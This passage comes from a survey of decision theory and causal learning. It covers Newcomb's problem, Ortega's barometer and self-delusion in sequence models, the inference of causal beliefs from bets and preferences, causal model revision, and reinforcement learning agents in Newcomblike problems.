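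Two versions of the smoking case show why Spohn still considers himself a causal decision theorist. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, he thinks you should smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, he thinks you should avoid having the desire, and so not smoke. For Spohn, evidence matters only when the decision itself is the common cause. Eells, whose tickle defence favours taking both boxes, had placed the common cause earlier, in something that influences both the decision and the prediction. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn with a different argument for taking one box, based on adding non-causal knowledge to a causal graph.

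Spohn's argument depends on when the agent decides. In the usual story, people start thinking about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that they may have been committed to taking one box all along and discover this by deliberating, much as you already believed there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

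Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different conclusion. If someone makes up her mind only when she is in front of the boxes, her decision comes too late to cause the prediction. Spohn's graph then has no arrow from her decision to the prediction, and even by his reasoning she should take both boxes.

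## How can an agent learn what it influences?

An agent needs a causal model to work out what else would change, whether it sets its act, its policy or its decision procedure. The examples so far have supplied that model, but a real agent has to build one from experience, including experience of its own acts. It can learn from those acts only if it treats them differently from everything else it observes.

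### Recognising an act as one's own

Ortega (2015), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, imagines a visitor from another planet who finds a barometer. She knows that low readings tend to go with rain and high readings with sun. She doesn't know whether the weather moves the needle or the needle controls the weather, and considers the two hypotheses equally likely. Suppose that on both hypotheses, rain and sun are equally common and the reading matches the weather 75% of the time. (Ortega pairs low readings with sun, the reverse of a real barometer.)

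Watching the barometer won't help her, because both hypotheses predict the same frequencies. For example, a low reading on a sunny day has a probability of ½ × ¼ = ⅛ under both.

Now suppose she pushes the needle down herself and then sees the sun. If the weather moves the needle, her push had no effect on the weather, so the probability of sun was ½. If the needle controls the weather, it was only ¼. Her confidence that the weather moves the needle should therefore rise to

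½ / (½ + ¼) = ⅔

If she had seen rain instead, it would have fallen to 40%. After ten pushes, followed by five sunny days and five rainy ones, it would be about 81%.

She learns from what follows the push but not from the push itself. In Ortega's model, this is because she updates her beliefs in two steps when she acts. First she changes her probabilities as an intervention would, which makes a low reading certain under both hypotheses, whatever the weather. Then she conditions on the low reading, but because it was already certain, she learns nothing about its causes. When she only observes a reading, she skips the first step.

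Ortega justifies the first step by describing experience as a game between the agent and the world, in which the world can make moves that the agent can't see. When the world moves the needle, the reading can depend on the hidden weather. The visitor hasn't seen the weather, so she can't make the reading depend on it, and she has to remove that dependence from her probabilities when she moves the needle herself.

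This justification is weaker in Newcomb's problem, where an agent's character influences its choice even if the agent doesn't know its own character. Ortega's account explains how to learn from acts that really are independent of hidden factors, but it doesn't show that an agent should treat every act as independent of them.

It also leaves open how the agent decides which events to mark as its own. One candidate is Herrmann's test of whether an event's probability follows its desirability. Once the visitor has marked the low reading as her act, she is certain of it, and her new probabilities don't show that she was ever undecided. Ortega asks whether an agent has to learn the criterion and whether it gains anything from distinguishing itself from the world. The barometer example suggests that the distinction does help, since a visitor who treated her pushes as observations would stay at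 50% forever.

### Mistaking one's own output for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens when a system doesn't mark its acts. The paper discusses sequence models, programs that learn to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word in a text. Such a program could imitate an expert by doing whatever it predicts the expert would do next.

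In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The program learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. It correctly concludes that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize.

Then the program has to choose for itself, without knowing where the prize is, and picks box 1 at random. If it conditions on this choice, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, because the expert would have opened box 1 only if the prize was there. If it had picked box 2, it would have become equally certain that the prize was there. If it treats the choice as an intervention, it still gives each box a 50% chance of holding the prize. Ortega and colleagues call the false certainty a delusion.

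Delusions can survive contrary evidence. Suppose the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator starts 20% confident that any given machine is the best, and plays machine 3 once.

| Confidence that machine 3 is best | If it pays out | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
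| Imitator conditions on its own play | 82% | 33% |
| Imitator treats its play as an intervention | 43% | 8% |

An imitator that conditions on its play becomes more confident in machine 3 even when it loses. It calculates that an expert would play machine 3 and lose with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 if that machine were best, but only 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 if another machine were. Ortega and colleagues ran each imitator three times, with 20 plays per run. The conditioning imitator settled on the wrong machine in two runs, while the intervening imitator ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three. Three runs are very few, but the calculation explains why the two imitators differed.

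The imitator's mistake is to apply the expert's probabilities to itself, so the example does not refute EDT. An evidential agent that knew it had picked a box at random would not treat its choice as evidence about the prize, and would therefore also be 50% confident.

A language model has the same problem, because the text from which it predicts the next word includes words it wrote earlier. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, saying the menu is tacos. Each time, the assistant agrees but says cheeseburgers again when next asked. Further training on such text will reinforce the error. The effect is small when the customer's words contain all the information the model needs. Similarly, an imitator that could see the prize would reach the same conclusion whether it conditioned on its own actions or treated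 them as interventions.

Their remedy is to have the program make its own choices during training, with an expert who knows the hidden facts then revealing what he would have done at each point. The program's score depends on the probability it gave to the expert's choice. Its own choices carry no information about the hidden facts during this training, so it learns not to treat them as evidence. Recordings can't replace a live expert, because when the program chooses differently from the recorded expert, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered training such an imitator from recordings alone to be an open problem.

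### Inferring causal beliefs from choices

An agent may have a causal model that an observer doesn't know. Decision theorists have long inferred people's probabilities from their bets, and Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, extends the method to causal beliefs. His agent first sets some of the variables, or none, and then bets on the rest.

In the lesion example, suppose a ticket pays $1 if a person gets cancer. If the agent sets nothing, it will pay 27.5 cents for a ticket that is valid only if the person smokes, and about 7.6 cents for one that is valid only if the person doesn't. The prices differ because smoking and cancer are correlated. But if the agent has given the person the lesion, it will pay 50 cents whether it then makes the person smoke or abstain. If it has removed the lesion, it will pay 5 cents either way.

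Under Schenone's definition, X causes Y if setting X can change the agent's bets on Y after the agent has set every other variable. So this agent believes that the lesion causes cancer and that smoking doesn't. Setting the other variables rules out indirect effects. For example, if ability affects earnings only through education, then once the agent has set someone's education, setting their ability won't change its bets on their earnings.

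Schenone then proposes three axioms:

- In any set of variables, at least one has no cause within the set.
- However many of a variable's direct causes the agent has observed or set, it would still pay something to learn the others.
- If neither of two variables causes the other, then an agent that knows the direct causes of both would pay nothing to learn one in order to predict the other.

His main result is that an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if an acyclic graph represents its beliefs after every possible intervention. There is only one such graph, and its arrows run from causes to effects as he defines them. For this result, he assumes that the agent maximises expected utility after each intervention, gives every combination of values a nonzero probability, and has a model that leaves out no common causes.

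These axioms don't let the agent calculate the effects of interventions from what it has observed, so Schenone adds a fourth. Once the agent knows the values of all of a variable's direct causes, its bets on that variable shouldn't depend on whether it observed those values or set them. With this axiom, the agent's beliefs after an intervention match Pearl's do-probabilities. Someone who thought that being forced to smoke caused harmful stress would violate the axiom.

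Schenone's agent never bets on a variable it is setting, so Levi's puzzle about betting on one's own acts doesn't arise. The axioms are rules for a statistician's model and don't describe how people bet.

In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) infer an agent's causal beliefs from how it ranks interventions, rather than from bets. These include conditional interventions, such as "if the gas is connected, turn the knob to 3". To find out what a cook believes about the grill, we can ask him to compare "set the flame to 1" with "set the flame to 1 and make the meat rare". Indifference suggests he thinks the meat would come out rare anyway. From enough such comparisons, we can recover a full set of structural equations.

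Halpern and Piermont prove that an agent's preferences satisfy five axioms if and only if they fit some causal model. The model consists of a set of acyclic equations, a probability for each setting of the background factors, and a utility for each outcome. The preferences fit the model if the agent always prefers the intervention with the higher expected utility. One axiom implies that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else.

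Several models may fit the same preferences. A cook who doesn't care whether meat is rare or medium will be indifferent between "set the flame to 1" and the same intervention with either result added, so his choices don't reveal which result he expects. The equations are unique, in the situations the agent considers possible, exactly when, for every intervention and every other variable, the agent could add only one value of that variable to the intervention without making it better or worse.

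Neither theory covers the visitor with the barometer, who doesn't know which way the causal arrow runs. Schenone's agent has a single acyclic graph, and Halpern and Piermont's agent is certain of the equations.

Both theories also assume that the agent's options are interventions, so they would give the wrong account of an evidential decision theorist's beliefs. On either theory, someone who prefers taking one box to taking both would seem to believe that her choice causes the million to be there. Price might accept that description of her, but most evidentialists would say they know their choice doesn't affect what is in the box.

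### Revising a causal model

In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) describe an agent that is unsure which causal model is true. It acts repeatedly, observes some of the results, and shifts its confidence towards the models that predicted them best. If it observes something that every model it was considering rules out, it abandons those models and adopts new beliefs that allow for what it saw.

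One example is the story of a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras, believing that people would hunt the snakes and reduce their number. In the model, the snake population is 0, 1 or 2, each unit costs the governor 2, and paying hunters costs him 1. He expects a population of 1 without the bounty and 0 with it, for payoffs of −2 and −1. But people start breeding cobras to collect the money, and many escape. The population rises to 2, and his payoff is −5. He had considered this outcome impossible, so he switches to a model that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

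The other example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members think the sun wouldn't rise without it. They assign a value of 9 to a day with the ritual and a sunrise, and expect a value of 0 if they skip the ritual. The sun rises each morning, which is consistent with both their model and the true one. They could discover their mistake only by skipping the ritual, which they think would be a disaster.

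Halpern and colleagues call this a *steady state*, in which the agent does what is best given its beliefs and the results give it no reason to change them. The tribe could follow the principle of intervention perfectly and still perform the ritual forever. The experimenter avoided this by varying the position of the barometer's dial.

If nothing is random and the true model is among those the agent could come to adopt, the agent always reaches a steady state, because there are finitely many models and each change of belief rules out at least one. But its final beliefs may be false, as the tribe example shows.

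When outcomes are random, the agent may never settle on an act. Suppose it can press one of two buttons, each of which pays out half the time. It is convinced that one button pays out 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. If it keeps pressing the left button, it will eventually conclude that the right one must be better. It then switches to the right button, until it concludes that the left one must be better after all. It never abandons its false assumption, because any series of wins and losses is possible if the assumption is true.

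An agent could also suspect that it has overlooked something without knowing what. Halpern and colleagues represent this by giving each act a probability of producing a surprise and assigning a value to being surprised. The agent then has a reason to experiment, but mainly when its familiar options are poor. The tribe is content with its daily 9, so it would probably continue the ritual.

### Learning from rewards

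An agent can also learn to choose without any causal model, by repeating actions that were followed by high rewards in similar situations. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that this rule, often called the law of effect, leads to EDT. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem many times, tries both options, and is predicted correctly 90% of the time whichever it chooses. Its average winnings from each option will approach the conditional expected utilities that EDT uses, so it learns to take one box.

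This result depends on what the predictor forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies programs that estimate the average reward for each act and usually choose the act with the highest estimate, but sometimes try others. If the predictor forecasts each individual choice with a fixed accuracy, this is an ordinary learning problem, and a program that solves it will take one box when the predictor is accurate enough.

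But suppose the predictor knows only the program's policy, the probability q that it takes one box, and fills the closed box with probability q. In Bell and colleagues' version, the closed box holds 10 or nothing and the other box holds 5. Taking one box is then worth 10q on average, and taking both is worth 10q + 5.

| Chance of taking one box | Average for one box | Average for both | Average overall |
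|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | 14.5 | 9.75 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.25 |

Taking both always looks 5 better, so the program does it more and more often, and its overall average falls. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program settles on a policy while continuing to try every act, and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, which here means taking both boxes. A program that stops experimenting can stay with one box, because it no longer collects the data that would show taking both would have paid more. Like the tribe, it doesn't test its habit, but it earns more as a result.

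An evidential agent that knew its own policy would also take both boxes here, because its individual act would give it no further evidence about the prediction. The tickle defence relies on the same reasoning.

In Death in Damascus, if travelling costs nothing, the only ratifiable policy, and the best one, is to choose each city half the time. But a program that nearly always picks the act with the higher estimated value can't follow that policy, so its own policy never settles.

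Bell and colleagues think that predictors often respond to policies in real life. Suppose a driverless car chose at random each day whether to drive cautiously, without other drivers knowing which it had chosen. The results might show that caution greatly reduces accidents and adds little travel time. But once other drivers learn that these cars are always cautious, they may cut in front of them, making their journeys longer and less safe. The experiment would miss this effect of a cautious policy because it measures only the effect of individual cautious acts.

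An agent's behaviour also depends on the source of its reward. Oesterheld (2019) points out that if an overseer rewards each act according to its expected utility, two decision theories are involved. The agent uses one to work out which act will earn the highest reward, and the overseer uses the other to calculate the reward. Which of the two theories describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation.

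In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent for situations where it has no good basis for assigning probabilities. An *infra-Bayesian* agent can keep a set of hypotheses without deciding how likely each one is, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. This rule resembles the cautious one that would have stopped the buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example from buying a box.

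In one test, the agent faced a Newcomb problem where the closed box held 10 or nothing and the other box held 1. The predictor again read the agent's policy. The agent took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold, because the smaller prize is a tenth of the larger one.

The agent didn't learn to take one box, since the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The worst-case rule didn't matter, because the agent had no doubts about how the problem worked. It took one box because it compared whole policies and accounted for each policy's effect on the prediction. A causal agent that could choose its policy before the predictor read it would do the same.

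The agent did have to learn in a separate experiment with two slot machines, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the player also occasionally lost 1,000 on the better machine. The infra-Bayesian agent did not start with any estimate of how likely its world was to be risky. When 99% of the worlds were risky, its catastrophe rate was 4%, the same as for an ordinary learner that started with the correct probability. An ordinary learner that started out only 1% confident that its world was risky had a catastrophe rate of 65%. But when only 1% of the worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution typically left its expected reward about 40 below that of a player who knew which world it was in. An ordinary learner with the correct probability fell short by about 0.4.
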